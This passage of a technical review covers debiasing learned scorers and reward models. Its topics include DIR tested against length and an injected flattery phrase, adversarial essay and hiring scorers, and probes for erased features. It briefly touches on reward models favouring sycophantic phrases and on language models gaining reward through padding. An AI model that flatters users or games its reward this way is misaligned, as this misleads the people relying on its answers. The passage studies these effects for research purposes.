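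To test flattery, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of some responses in HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. They varied the share of the data with the phrase and how often the phrase appeared in the better response. They then measured accuracy on unedited test pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to the worse response. The table shows the results when 80% of the training data had the phrase.

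| Share of phrases in the better response | Ordinary: unedited pairs | Ordinary: phrase added | DIR: unedited pairs | DIR: phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

The last row shows the intended case. Flattery predicted the better response, so the ordinary reward model lost 6.7 points when the phrase appeared in the worse one, while DIR lost only 1.0.

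But a reward model that ignored the phrase would be equally accurate with and without it, and DIR's accuracy often changed. In the middle row, the phrase was equally common in better and worse responses, yet adding it to the worse response raised DIR's accuracy by 4.1 points. DIR seems to have learned to count the phrase against a response. Across the nine settings Li and colleagues tried, DIR's accuracy changed less than the ordinary model's in only five. DIR was more accurate than the ordinary model with the phrase added in all nine, but that doesn't show that it ignored the phrase. Real flattery also varies far more than one fixed sentence, so it would probably be harder to hide from a reward model.

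DIR can use several classifiers at once. In one experiment, 40% of the training data contained a particular phrase, which appeared in the better response 70% of the time.

| Reward model | Accuracy with flattery added | Correlation with length | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.481 | 39.9% |
| Flattery classifier only | 88.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Length classifier only | not reported | 0.424 | 44.3% |
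| Both classifiers | 84.4% | 0.445 | 46.9% |

With both classifiers, DIR kept most of the reduction in length correlation but less than a third of the improvement against flattery. When 80% of the data had the phrase, it kept most of both improvements. It is therefore unclear how many features a developer can hide this way without weakening the protection against each one.

### Language models trained with DIR

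Li and colleagues used PPO to train two language models against several reward models, then averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The ordinary reward model is a public one from Skywork.

| Language model | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Shen and colleagues' method | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.8% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 66.2% |
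| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 55.7% | 56.9% | 57.9% | 59.3% |

DIR had the highest average for both language models. But about three-quarters of the first model's improvement came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. The short round of PPO probably changed how the model phrased its answers rather than teaching it that many facts. Accuracy on Race, a reading test, fell from 66.5% to 62.0%. The improvement over the model trained on the ordinary reward model was spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

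DIR training shortened the first model's responses to open-ended requests without making them lose more often. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the DIR-trained version averaged 679 tokens per response and won 54.3% of comparisons against the baseline, which averaged 754, as judged by another language model. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, it won 31.3% of comparisons with GPT-4, while the version trained with Skywork's reward model won 29.4%. After a statistical adjustment for length, these figures fell to 19.7% and 13.2%. The second language model won slightly less often than its Skywork-trained counterpart before the adjustment (9.5% against 10.2%) and more often after it (5.5% against 3.9%).

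The penalty can also go directly into DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the benchmark average from 64.9% to 66.0%. For the other language model, Li and colleagues report an increase from 53.3% to 60.1%, but their nine individual scores average 56.3%, so the real gain is probably about 3 points, not 7.

### Can the results be compared?

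ODIN, CoLD and DIR all add a measure of dependence to the scoring loss, but they measure different things.

| Method | What it penalizes | Where it looks for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Straight-line correlation between reward and length | Mostly across responses to different prompts |
| CoLD | Squared straight-line correlation between score and length | Across single steps |
| DIR | Whatever a small classifier can detect in the representation | Between two responses to the same prompt |

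The remaining correlations with length, about zero for ODIN and 0.468 for DIR, don't show that ODIN removes length bias better, because the methods were tested and trained on different data. Chen and colleagues measured ODIN's correlation on ordinary responses from the same collection as its training data. DIR's comes from RM-Bench, which deliberately includes concise and detailed versions of the same answer. The better response was usually longer in ODIN's training data, OpenAssistant, but shorter on average in DIR's, the Skywork pairs.

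Direct comparisons are scarce, and they come from researchers testing older methods against their own. Zheng and colleagues found that Shen and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 1.3 points on the Llama solutions but lowered it by 1.9 and 0.9 points on the other two sets. They also tested Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, a 2025 method that separates length from quality but recombines them according to the request, since some requests call for long answers. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, which scored single steps, it lowered accuracy on all three sets and chose longer solutions than the ordinary scorer did. The method was designed for whole responses, so these results may be weak evidence of how well it scores them. Li and colleagues found that it had the second-highest benchmark average on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, behind DIR. Neither group included ODIN in its main comparison.

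## What happened when essay and hiring scorers were trained this way?

Hiding the essay question from a grader helped it agree with human markers on questions outside its training data. Hiding gender from a hiring scorer brought its scores for men and women closer together, although deleting gendered words from the CVs brought them closer still. Both experiments used gradient reversal, as the faithfulness metric did. Because their aims differed, lower agreement with human scores would be a failure for the essay grader but could be a sign of success for the hiring scorer.

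### Hiding the essay question

A school that sets a new essay question has no marked answers to train a grader on. Zhang and colleagues designed ATOP, an essay grader, for this situation. It learns from marked essays on other questions, which they call topics, and from unmarked essays on the new one.

ATOP leaves the language model BERT unchanged and trains only a few added parts. These are mainly soft prompts, which are short lists of vectors placed before the essay as if they were extra words. Eight vectors are shared across all topics and are meant to capture general qualities such as grammar and organization. Another eight vary by topic and are meant to capture qualities that depend on the question, such as relevance. Training adjusts about 0.43 million numbers, compared with 110 million in the whole of BERT.

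In each round of training, ATOP first trains the shared vectors to help with scoring and to defeat seven adversaries, one for each marked topic. Each adversary learns to distinguish essays on its own topic from essays on the new one. ATOP then trains the topic-specific vectors for scoring alone. Essays on the new topic have no marks, so ATOP gives each one a provisional level, from poor to excellent, based on its predictions for the most similar essays on that topic.

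This design doesn't remove every trace of the topic. The topic-specific vectors can put back topic information that the shared ones hide. The scorer also receives 86 simpler measurements, including some of length, which are added to the representation after the adversaries read it. Length alone reveals a lot about the topic, because essays on four topics are about 150 words long and those on another are about 650.

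Zhang and colleagues tested ATOP on ASAP++, a collection of 12,987 student essays on eight topics, treating each topic in turn as the new one. Quadratic weighted kappa, the measure of agreement with human graders, averaged 0.594 with the adversaries and 0.575 without them. The best earlier method in the comparison also reached 0.575, so ATOP would only have tied with it without the adversaries. The effect depended on what the grader was scoring:

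| Quality | Kappa with adversaries | Kappa without adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.683 | 0.639 |
| Organization | 0.531 | 0.485 |
| Word choice | 0.610 | 0.562 |
| Language | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Topic adherence | 0.618 | 0.625 |

Agreement rose most for qualities that have little to do with the question and fell slightly for topic adherence, which a grader can't judge without knowing the topic. This pattern is expected, but the drops are under 0.01 and could be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

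The adversaries also lowered agreement slightly on three of the eight topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these topics, written for 10th-grade students, differ too much from the others for alignment to help. But the two narrative topics also differ from the rest, and agreement rose most on them (by 0.043 and 0.054).

### Hiding gender in a hiring scorer

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained their hiring scorer on FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs balanced between men and women. Each CV has a short biography, numerical ratings of qualifications such as education and experience, and two scores. The fair score depends on qualifications and occupation, while the biased score is lower for women. The researchers trained only on the biased scores, because a real employer would rarely have anything else, and kept the fair ones for testing.

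Hiding gender can undo this kind of bias. Suppose the biased score is 0.2 below the fair score for every woman and equal to it for every man. A scorer that minimizes squared error and can't tell men from women does best by subtracting 0.1 from everybody, which leaves the candidates in the order of their fair scores. But each prediction is now 0.1 away from its biased label, so the measured error rises even though the ranking has improved. (This assumes that men and women are equally qualified, as they are on average in FairCVdb.)

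The researchers used nine pretrained models to turn the biographies into numbers. A small network combined these numbers with the qualifications, and its shared representation fed a scoring head and a reversed gender predictor. An automatic search chose λ and the other settings by the rule described earlier. It looked for the smallest gap between men's and women's scores with an error at most 30% above that of the version chosen for error alone. The paper doesn't list the chosen values of λ.

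They measured the gap as the KL divergence between the two groups' predicted scores, which is zero if the distributions are identical. They also repeated the experiment on "scrubbed" biographies, without names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. These are averages over the nine models, calculated from the published results:

| Biographies and training | Error against biased scores | Gap between men's and women's scores | Gender balance of top 100 (1 is equal) | Share of the best 100 candidates found |
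|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no adversary | 0.057 | 0.227 | 0.28 | 67% |
| Original, with adversary | 0.039 | 0.092 | 0.55 | 76% |
| Scrubbed, no adversary | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.75 | 74% |
| Scrubbed, with adversary | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.76 | 78% |

On the original biographies, the adversary reduced the gap for all nine models. With RoBERTa, one of the nine, the number of women in the top 100 rose from 23 to 40. The published percentages imply that 51 women and 49 men belonged in the top 100. The ordinary scorer found 18 of those women and 44 of those men, while the adversarial scorer found 35 of the women and still found 44 of the men.

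The fall in error is surprising, since hiding gender should make the biased scores harder to predict. It probably arises because the researchers chose the ordinary scorer, like the adversarial one, partly for its small gap. Without an adversary, the search could reduce the gap only through settings such as training time and dropout, which make the scorer fit the labels less well overall. So the lower error doesn't show that hiding gender makes a scorer more accurate.

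Scrubbing the text reduced the gap much more than the adversary did. A classifier could still identify gender from the scrubbed CVs with 75% to 80% accuracy, compared with at least 97% from the originals. Adding the adversary to scrubbed text found more of the best candidates but did not reduce the average gap further.

Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, had already trained a scorer on the same data against a gender classifier, with λ fixed at 0.1. With BERT, the share of women in a shortlist of 500 rose from 30.6% to 45.8%, and the share of the truly best candidates who made the list rose from 71.2% to 83.0%. Removing gendered words instead gave a more balanced list (49.2% women), but it included only 75.4% of the best candidates.

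A scorer that Peña and colleagues trained on the fair scores found only 78.2% of the best candidates, even though those scores define who the best candidates are. The same happened with RoBERTa. Peña and colleagues suggest that hiding gender leads the scorer to use the other information in a CV. But a scorer trained on fair scores shouldn't learn to use gender either, so part of the improvement may come from a side effect of adversarial training, such as less overfitting, or from chance.

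### Transfer, fairness and validity

How to measure success depends on why a feature is hidden. ATOP hides the essay topic so that the scorer transfers better to new topics. Human marks on the new topic are still the standard, so higher agreement with them is a success, even if the topic can still be detected in the representation.

The hiring scorers are trained to hide gender for fairness, but their labels may be biased, so a better scorer may agree with them less. Researchers therefore measure the gap between groups and, if they have fair scores, how many qualified people from each group the scorer identifies.

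Hiding length or density from the scorer is meant to improve validity, the extent to which the score measures quality rather than something that merely accompanies it. Validity should improve where the shortcut is misleading, as it did for faithful summaries that copy little, even if agreement with human ratings falls elsewhere.

The earlier warning against choosing λ only by agreement with human scores therefore also applies to hiring scorers, but not to a grader like ATOP.

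### Should every group get the same scores?

Peña and colleagues use two standards of fairness. Statistical parity requires a scorer to select the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to select the same share of the people in each group who deserve selection. The 4/5 rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, is based on parity. Under this rule, a hiring rate for one group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate is initial evidence of discrimination, but not proof.

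The argument for parity is strongest when the labels are biased. Suppose 50 men and 50 women deserve a job, but past raters recognized all of the men and only 30 of the women. A scorer that selects exactly those 80 people matches the raters' labels perfectly for both groups, so it passes an equal-opportunity test based on those labels. Comparing the selection rates of men and women exposes the problem without relying on the labels.

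On the other hand, the groups who apply may really differ. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) reports examiners' average scores on a business English speaking test marked from 0 to 6. Men and women both averaged 3.69, so a scorer that gave them equal averages would match the examiners. But Dutch speakers averaged 4.46 and Gujarati speakers 3.31, so a scorer that gave these two groups equal averages would remove a gap of more than a point. Some of that gap is probably real, since Dutch is closely related to English, though examiners may also favor accents they know.

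Parity can also coexist with poor decisions. An employer could meet it by hiring the best men and choosing women at random.

The disagreement is about how much of a gap in the labels comes from bias, which can't be determined from the labels alone. The question doesn't arise in FairCVdb because its creators balanced the fair scores between men and women. In real applicant pools, there is no guarantee that the correct scores would be balanced. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), for example, reports significant racial disparities in an analysis of 1,746 positions. Such disparities are a good reason to investigate, but an employer can't work out from them what the correct scores would have been.

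### Tests on real essays and speech

Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, used about 30,800 real essays by native speakers and learners of English. Among essays that human markers had scored above 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, they measured how much more the grader underrated learners than native speakers. This measure is closer to equality of opportunity than to parity because it compares essays with similarly high human marks.

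An adversary reduced the gap from 0.103 to 0.071 but also lowered kappa from 0.728 to 0.701. Another method did better on both measures, with a gap of 0.062 and a kappa of 0.756. It trained the grader to give similar representations to a native speaker's essay and a learner's essay when the two had nearly the same mark.

The comparison may understate what adversarial training can do, since Fan and Yun report only one value of λ, 0.1. About two-thirds of the learners' essays also came from a collection with no native speakers, so the training may have removed information about which collection an essay came from. Even a fair grader could show some gap. If learners score lower on average, a very high mark for a learner is more likely to be a marker's error in the learner's favor, and a good grader would predict a lower mark.

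There appears to be no published study of a deployed grader trained with gradient reversal. In the closest recent work, *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) trained a grader on transcripts from 6,642 submissions from Speak & Improve, an online platform for practicing spoken English. They penalized the rank correlation between the grader's scores and the number of words. They wanted the scores to be valid, because learners could otherwise raise their marks just by talking for longer. They cite an older study in which an essay scorer gave its top mark to a text that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times.

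The ordinary grader's scores correlated with word count at 0.874, compared with 0.659 for the human marks. A λ of about 0.13 lowered the grader's correlation to the human level, and Gao and colleagues describe its accuracy there as still competitive. Larger values of λ reduced both accuracy and the correlation more sharply. Gao and colleagues suggest that a test designer might accept the lower accuracy to discourage cheating.

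The human marks' correlation with word count, 0.659, is a better target than zero, since better speakers often have more to say. But it is probably a little too low because of the rating errors discussed earlier. If the marks had a reliability of 0.8, for example, true ability would have a correlation of about 0.659/√0.8 = 0.74 with word count. Gao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, to grade without training it on the marks. Its scores had a similar correlation with word count (0.733) and agreed with the human marks almost as well as the ordinary grader's did (0.755 compared with 0.761). A grader can apparently be about this accurate while relying much less on word count than the ordinary grader does.

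## Is the feature really gone after training?

Some information about the feature usually remains in the encoder's representation. If the adversary does no better than guessing when training ends, this shows only that the adversary can't detect the feature with its final parameters. A new classifier trained on the same representation can often still detect it.

### How the adversary can lose while the feature remains

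Let the representation be h = w·s, where s is the shortcut feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the adversary predict s as a·h. Half its mean squared error is ½(1 − aw)². When both weights are near zero and λ is 1, the encoder's update to w and the adversary's update to a are approximately

w ← w − μ·a

a ← a + μ·w

Suppose μ = 0.1, and training starts at w = 0.1 and a = 0. After 16 steps w is almost zero, and the feature seems to be gone. But a has grown to about 0.11, which keeps pushing w down. After 31 steps w is −0.12, so the feature is back with its sign reversed. The two weights keep oscillating in this way, and the swings slowly grow.

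The adversary's loss stays between 0.49 and 0.51 throughout, close to the 0.5 it would get by guessing. Yet at any step where w isn't zero, a fresh predictor could recover s exactly by dividing h by w. Real representations contain noise, and the scoring loss also affects w, but the adversary can still do no better than guessing while a fresh predictor recovers the feature.

### Testing with a fresh probe

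A better test uses a probe, a new classifier trained after the scorer is finished:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that it can no longer adapt.
2. Compute representations for texts that played no part in its training.
3. Train the probe on some of these texts to predict the feature, preferably with a larger network than the adversary and until it stops improving.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining texts, and compare this with guessing and with a probe trained in the same way on a scorer that had no adversary.

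*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) made the test well known. Elazar and Goldberg trained small networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary with gradient reversal tried to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender or age. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

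| Main task | Hidden attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training adversaries all ended with accuracy within about 4 points of 50%. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary was at 49.0% when the probe reached 56.0%, although both had the same architecture and used the same data. Adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing in that experiment, but it removed very little information about gender.

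Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, question part of this result in a follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They tested the gender and age probes on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, where most did little better than guessing, whether or not the network had been trained with an adversary. Without an adversary, accuracy for age fell from 67.9% on the original collection of tweets to about 50% or 51% on the other texts. The probes had apparently learned quirks of the original collection, which would not bias decisions about new texts.

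Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which had shown the largest leak. This problem is also smaller for a length probe, because a word count means the same thing in every collection. The probe could still learn that essays on a certain topic are long, so it needs testing on new topics.

*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) is about a task in which a model judges whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In a popular data set, the hypothesis alone often reveals the answer; the word "nobody", for example, tends to signal a contradiction. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis is right about 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

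The researchers trained the hypothesis encoder against an adversary that predicted the label from its output. A new classifier on the frozen encoder then did nearly as well as the ordinary hypothesis-only model. However, a classifier on a random, untrained encoder reached 63.3%. Both encoders used fixed pretrained word vectors, which already distinguish words like "nobody". Probing a random encoder therefore helps show how much of a leak comes from the input and how much from what the encoder learned.

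### Can we trust the probe?

A probe's success doesn't prove that the feature is still there. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that probes also use whatever correlates with the feature.

Suppose half the essays in a set are good and half are bad, and 80% of the good ones are long and 80% of the bad ones are short. If an encoder keeps quality and discards length entirely, a probe can still guess length with 80% accuracy. An encoder that also keeps a weak trace of length can give the same accuracy, if the trace changes how confident the probe is without changing any of its guesses. So 80% accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder has discarded length entirely.

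Probes can even use quality when they don't need to. Here are four essays, each with one number in the representation for length and one for quality:

| Essay | Length number | Quality number | Distance from boundary, length only | Distance from boundary, length + quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Short, bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Long, bad | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
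| Short, good | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Across the four essays, the length number alone separates long from short perfectly, and quality does not predict length. But many classifiers tend toward the boundary farthest from the nearest example. Adding the length and quality numbers raises that distance from 1 to 1.41, so a probe of this kind gives quality as much weight as length. An encoder trained to defeat it would be penalized for encoding information about quality.

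Kumar and colleagues prove that adversarial removal can fail for this reason in a simplified case, with a frozen representation and linear layers. Their experiments drop those restrictions. They measure reliance on a feature by accuracy on examples where the usual correlation is reversed:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy of the model / accuracy of a clean model|

where the clean model is one trained on data in which the feature never varies. If the clean model gets 80% of these examples right and the tested model gets 60%, the spuriousness is 0.25.

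Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score in a natural language inference task but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference in two tasks with tweets. In an artificial task, the model had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and sentence length was the shortcut. The score was zero for the ordinary model and higher for the model trained to hide length.

Neither result settles whether the feature is gone. A probe that scores above chance may be using legitimate information, and an adversary whose accuracy has fallen to its expected floor may have missed the feature.

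### What recent tests add

One answer to Kumar and colleagues is to probe only among examples of the same quality. If all the essays have the same mark, a probe can't use differences in marks to guess their length. (It may still use real differences in quality that the marks miss.)

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to hide the presence of a chest tube in representations of X-rays while keeping the information needed to diagnose a collapsed lung. They edited the finished representations mathematically rather than using an adversary. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After the edit, a probe could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. The edit looked successful only when all the images were tested together, because a probe then predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone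 would have.

The appendix of *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a similar test within each class and a test with a nonlinear probe, because the paper's main experiments only measure what a linear probe can find. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who has the representations. This can reveal a trace of the feature that changes a probe's confidence but not its predictions.

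*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that a new representation hides a feature completely, and loses nothing else, if it is independent of the feature and the original representation can be reconstructed perfectly from the two together. The proof assumes that the feature is independent of everything else worth keeping, which isn't true of length if better essays tend to be longer. Training also isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal solution, so Simai and colleagues still test their results with nonlinear probes. They describe earlier adversarial methods as often incomplete and sometimes unstable.

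### Three meanings of "removed"

Researchers who report that they removed length from a scorer may mean any of these:

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | Nothing can predict length from the representation | Fresh probes |
| Uncorrelated | The score has no relationship with length in the data | Correlation, or a more general measure of dependence |
| Insensitive | The score stays the same when only length changes | Edited outputs |

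If length can't be read from a scorer's representation, the score must be uncorrelated with length. A correlation therefore shows, even without a probe, that the representation still carries information about length. DIR's reward still had a correlation of 0.468 with length on RM-Bench, so its representation must still carry that information there.

Length can remain readable from a scorer's representations even when the score ignores it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied inference models that tend to predict entailment when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. One debiasing method, which gave less weight to examples that a small biased model found easy, raised accuracy from 38.9% to 75.3% on cases where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. But a probe's accuracy at detecting the overlap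 also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%. This shows that a model can rely on a feature less while representing it more clearly, but the method didn't use an adversary, so the result is not evidence that adversaries have the same effect.

It is more surprising that even an unreadable feature can affect the score. Suppose quality T and length S both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Let the representation be a single number, which is also the score:

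h = T − 0.5·S

The covariance of the score h with length S is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and for jointly normal variables that means independence, so no probe could recover length from h. The score also has a correlation of 0.87 with quality. But if a writer makes a text one standard deviation longer without improving it, its score falls by 0.5. The scorer penalizes length just enough to cancel the advantage that longer texts have in quality, which is why length can't be detected in the score.

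The score h = T would be insensitive to length but would have a correlation of 0.5 with it, because longer texts are better in this example. So if quality and length are related, a scorer can't generally track quality while being both uncorrelated with length and insensitive to it. He and colleagues prove a related result for a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no feature that are associated. Any representation that is independent of the feature but informative about the label must contain some information about the feature among examples with the same label.

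For a scorer meant to measure quality, it matters most that the score is insensitive to the shortcut feature. If that feature is length, a student or a language model shouldn't gain from padding a text, or lose because a correct answer needs more words. Making the feature unreadable from the representation matters more if another developer will train a new scoring head on that representation, or if the representation has to keep something private. Removing the correlation between the score and the feature is the right aim if different groups ought to receive the same scores on average.

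### Why training fails in practice

The simplest reason a feature survives training is that the adversary was too weak. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, found that adversaries with two or three hidden layers worked better than those with one. But size can't be the only reason, because Elazar and Goldberg's probe recovered the features despite being no larger than their adversary. Widening the adversary helped to hide gender and age at some sizes but never helped with race. A more likely explanation is that the adversary lagged behind an encoder that kept changing, while the probe was trained on a fixed one.

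Using several adversaries at once can make it harder for a feature to stay hidden in the encoding, because the encoder has to fool all of them. In the sentiment experiment, the probe's accuracy at predicting race fell from 56.0% to 54.8% with five adversaries, but rose to 57.4% with two. With ten, the model could not learn the main task at all. Raising λ to 5 also left the sentiment classifier at chance accuracy. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias without demographic labels, describes an early attempt at adversarial training that was abandoned as "highly unstable and impractical".

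Grand and Belinkov describe this instability in more detail. Their model answered questions about images, and the adversary tried to predict the answer from the question alone. When the weight on the adversary's loss was above 1, many training runs failed because the gradients exploded. On one test set, whose answers were distributed differently from those in the training data, the ordinary model scored 38.8% and the adversarial one 36.3%. Leaving out the adversary's gradient for 2,000 steps, then phasing it in over another 4,000, raised the adversarial model's score to 42.3%.

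The same delay didn't help on an older version of the test, where the ordinary model began to overfit about twice as quickly. Grand and Belinkov suspect that strong shortcuts need an early adversary. If λ rises too fast, training may become unstable, but if it rises too late, the model may already depend on the shortcut. (They chose their settings using the test set, as earlier researchers had, so the improvements may be somewhat overstated.)

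Their adversary also removed useful information. When asked which animal was in a picture, one model answered "beach". It had learned to ignore the parts of the question that show what kind of answer is wanted, and named whatever stood out in the image. A probe for the shortcut would not reveal this kind of damage.

Another problem is that the scorer may reward a stand-in for the feature. An adversary that predicts the number of words may not detect a scorer that rewards the number of sentences among texts of equal length. A writer could then raise the score by splitting sentences. Elazar and Goldberg found something similar. Tweets whose authors' race the probes consistently identified contained significantly rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed. The researchers suggest that rare words appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide the information about race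 that they carry.

Finally, a feature that is hidden in the training data may reappear in new data. Elazar and Goldberg's probe for race did better on tweets that the adversarial training had not used, at 59.7% compared with 56.0%. In the example with h = T − 0.5·S, length is hidden only because its correlation with quality is 0.5. If the scorer is used on data where the two are unrelated, its scores will have a correlation of −0.45 with length. This is a particular risk for reward models, because reinforcement learning changes the responses they score.

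### What to report about a debiased scorer

A convincing report would include these checks:

1. The accuracy of several kinds of fresh probe on new texts, next to guessing, an untreated scorer and a random encoder.
2. The same probes within narrow ranges of human score.
3. The relationship between score and feature, both overall and among responses to the same prompt, next to the relationship between human scores and the feature.
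4. The change in score when an edit adds or removes only the feature, and when an edit changes only quality. A scorer that responds to neither is useless.
5. The results of these edits for likely stand-ins, such as sentence count and formatting when the hidden feature is length.
6. Results on new topics and systems and, for a reward model, on responses from a language model trained with it.
7. The spread of results over repeated training runs and several values of λ.
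8. The effect of the same procedure on a scorer that never used the feature. Kumar and colleagues recommend this check because a sound method should not make such a scorer start using it.

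## What does ignoring the feature cost in accuracy?

Removing a shortcut feature usually lowers a scorer's agreement with human judges on familiar data, because the feature helps predict their scores there. It can raise agreement on new data where the feature no longer predicts quality. The loss is larger when training removes length information across a whole data set than when it does so only among texts of equal quality.

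### A worked example

Suppose that quality Q and length S each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. The scorer's only inputs are S and a measure of content, C, which equals Q plus independent noise with variance 1. Its score is a weighted sum of C and S.

The table compares three scorers of this kind on familiar data and on new data where length is no longer related to quality, perhaps because writers have learned to pad their text.

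| Scorer | Formula | Correlation with quality, familiar data | Correlation with quality, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without restrictions | 0.39C + 0.37S | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Best that is uncorrelated with length | C − 0.6S | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Content alone | C | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The combination C − 0.6S has a covariance of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with length and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 with quality. Its variance is 2 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 1.64, so its correlation with quality is 0.64/√1.64 = 0.50.

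The unrestricted scorer is the best of the three on familiar data and the worst on new data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would conclude that removing length was a mistake.

C − 0.6S does worse than C on both kinds of data. C rises with length only because longer texts are better on average, so subtracting 0.6S to cancel that rise removes real information about quality. C − 0.6S would beat C if longer texts became worse than shorter ones, because the deduction for length would then happen to be right. With a correlation of −0.6 between length and quality, C − 0.6S would reach 0.77.

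### Marginal and conditional independence

C − 0.6S satisfies marginal independence, meaning the score carries no information about length across the whole dataset. (The example assumes normal distributions, so zero correlation means independence.) Conditional independence requires instead that the score carry no information about length among texts of equal true quality.

In the example, conditional independence requires the scorer to use C alone. Among texts with the same Q, C varies only because of noise unrelated to length. Adding any nonzero multiple of S would make the score depend on length within that group.

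An ordinary adversary enforces marginal independence. To enforce the conditional form, the developer gives the adversary the quality label as a second input:

```
ordinary:     s_hat = adversary(reverse(h, λ))
conditional:  s_hat = adversary(reverse(h, λ), y)
```

The adversary can now use the label y to predict that a good text is probably long. The encoder can't prevent that, because y doesn't pass through it. The encoder is penalized only if h contains information about length that y doesn't.

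In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, an ordinary adversary given no information has a loss of 0.5. Giving it C lowers the loss to 0.41, so the penalty pushes the encoder away from C. A conditional adversary given only the true quality has a loss of 0.32, and adding C doesn't lower it, so the penalty doesn't push the encoder to change. The finished scorer doesn't need the quality label, because the developer discards the adversary after training.

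In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) use a separate adversary for each value of a yes-or-no label. They also weight errors on the two values equally, so that the more common value doesn't dominate. On balanced data, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier ones. On an imbalanced data set, it was the only method that equalized error rates between groups, but it lost accuracy. For numerical ratings, a developer could train one adversary for each band of scores, though each adversary would have fewer examples.

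DIR's classifier in effect receives the label too, because its input is always the better response's representation minus the worse one's. The goal of DIR is therefore conditional independence given the label.

### What noisy or biased ratings do

The developer has human ratings, not true quality. Suppose each rating H is Q plus a random error, with reliability r (the share of the ratings' variance that comes from true quality). Among texts with equal ratings, the longer ones are still better on average, because raters were more likely to have underrated them. An adversary that receives H therefore pushes the scorer to hide some real quality too. In the example, the weight on length relative to C becomes

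−0.6(1 − r) / (1 − 0.36r)

| Reliability of ratings | Weight on length | Correlation with quality, familiar data | Correlation with quality, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.37 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0 | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

So noise gradually turns the conditional requirement into the marginal one. Averaging several raters' scores for each text would reduce the problem.

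Systematic bias has the opposite effect. If raters reward length, so that H = Q + 0.5S, a scorer that reproduces H exactly will pass the conditional test even though it rewards padding, because texts with the same H get the same score whatever their length. A conditional adversary can't remove a bias that is already in its labels, which is also why hiring scorers trained on biased scores usually aim for parity between groups.

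### Which form do the data call for?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, connect this choice to the way the data arose. They want a predictor whose output stays the same when only the unwanted feature changes, which is what the previous section called insensitivity. Ordinary data never contain both versions of the same text, so a developer can't check this directly. But an insensitive predictor must satisfy one of the two independence conditions, depending on the causes behind the data:

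| How the feature and label came to be linked | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
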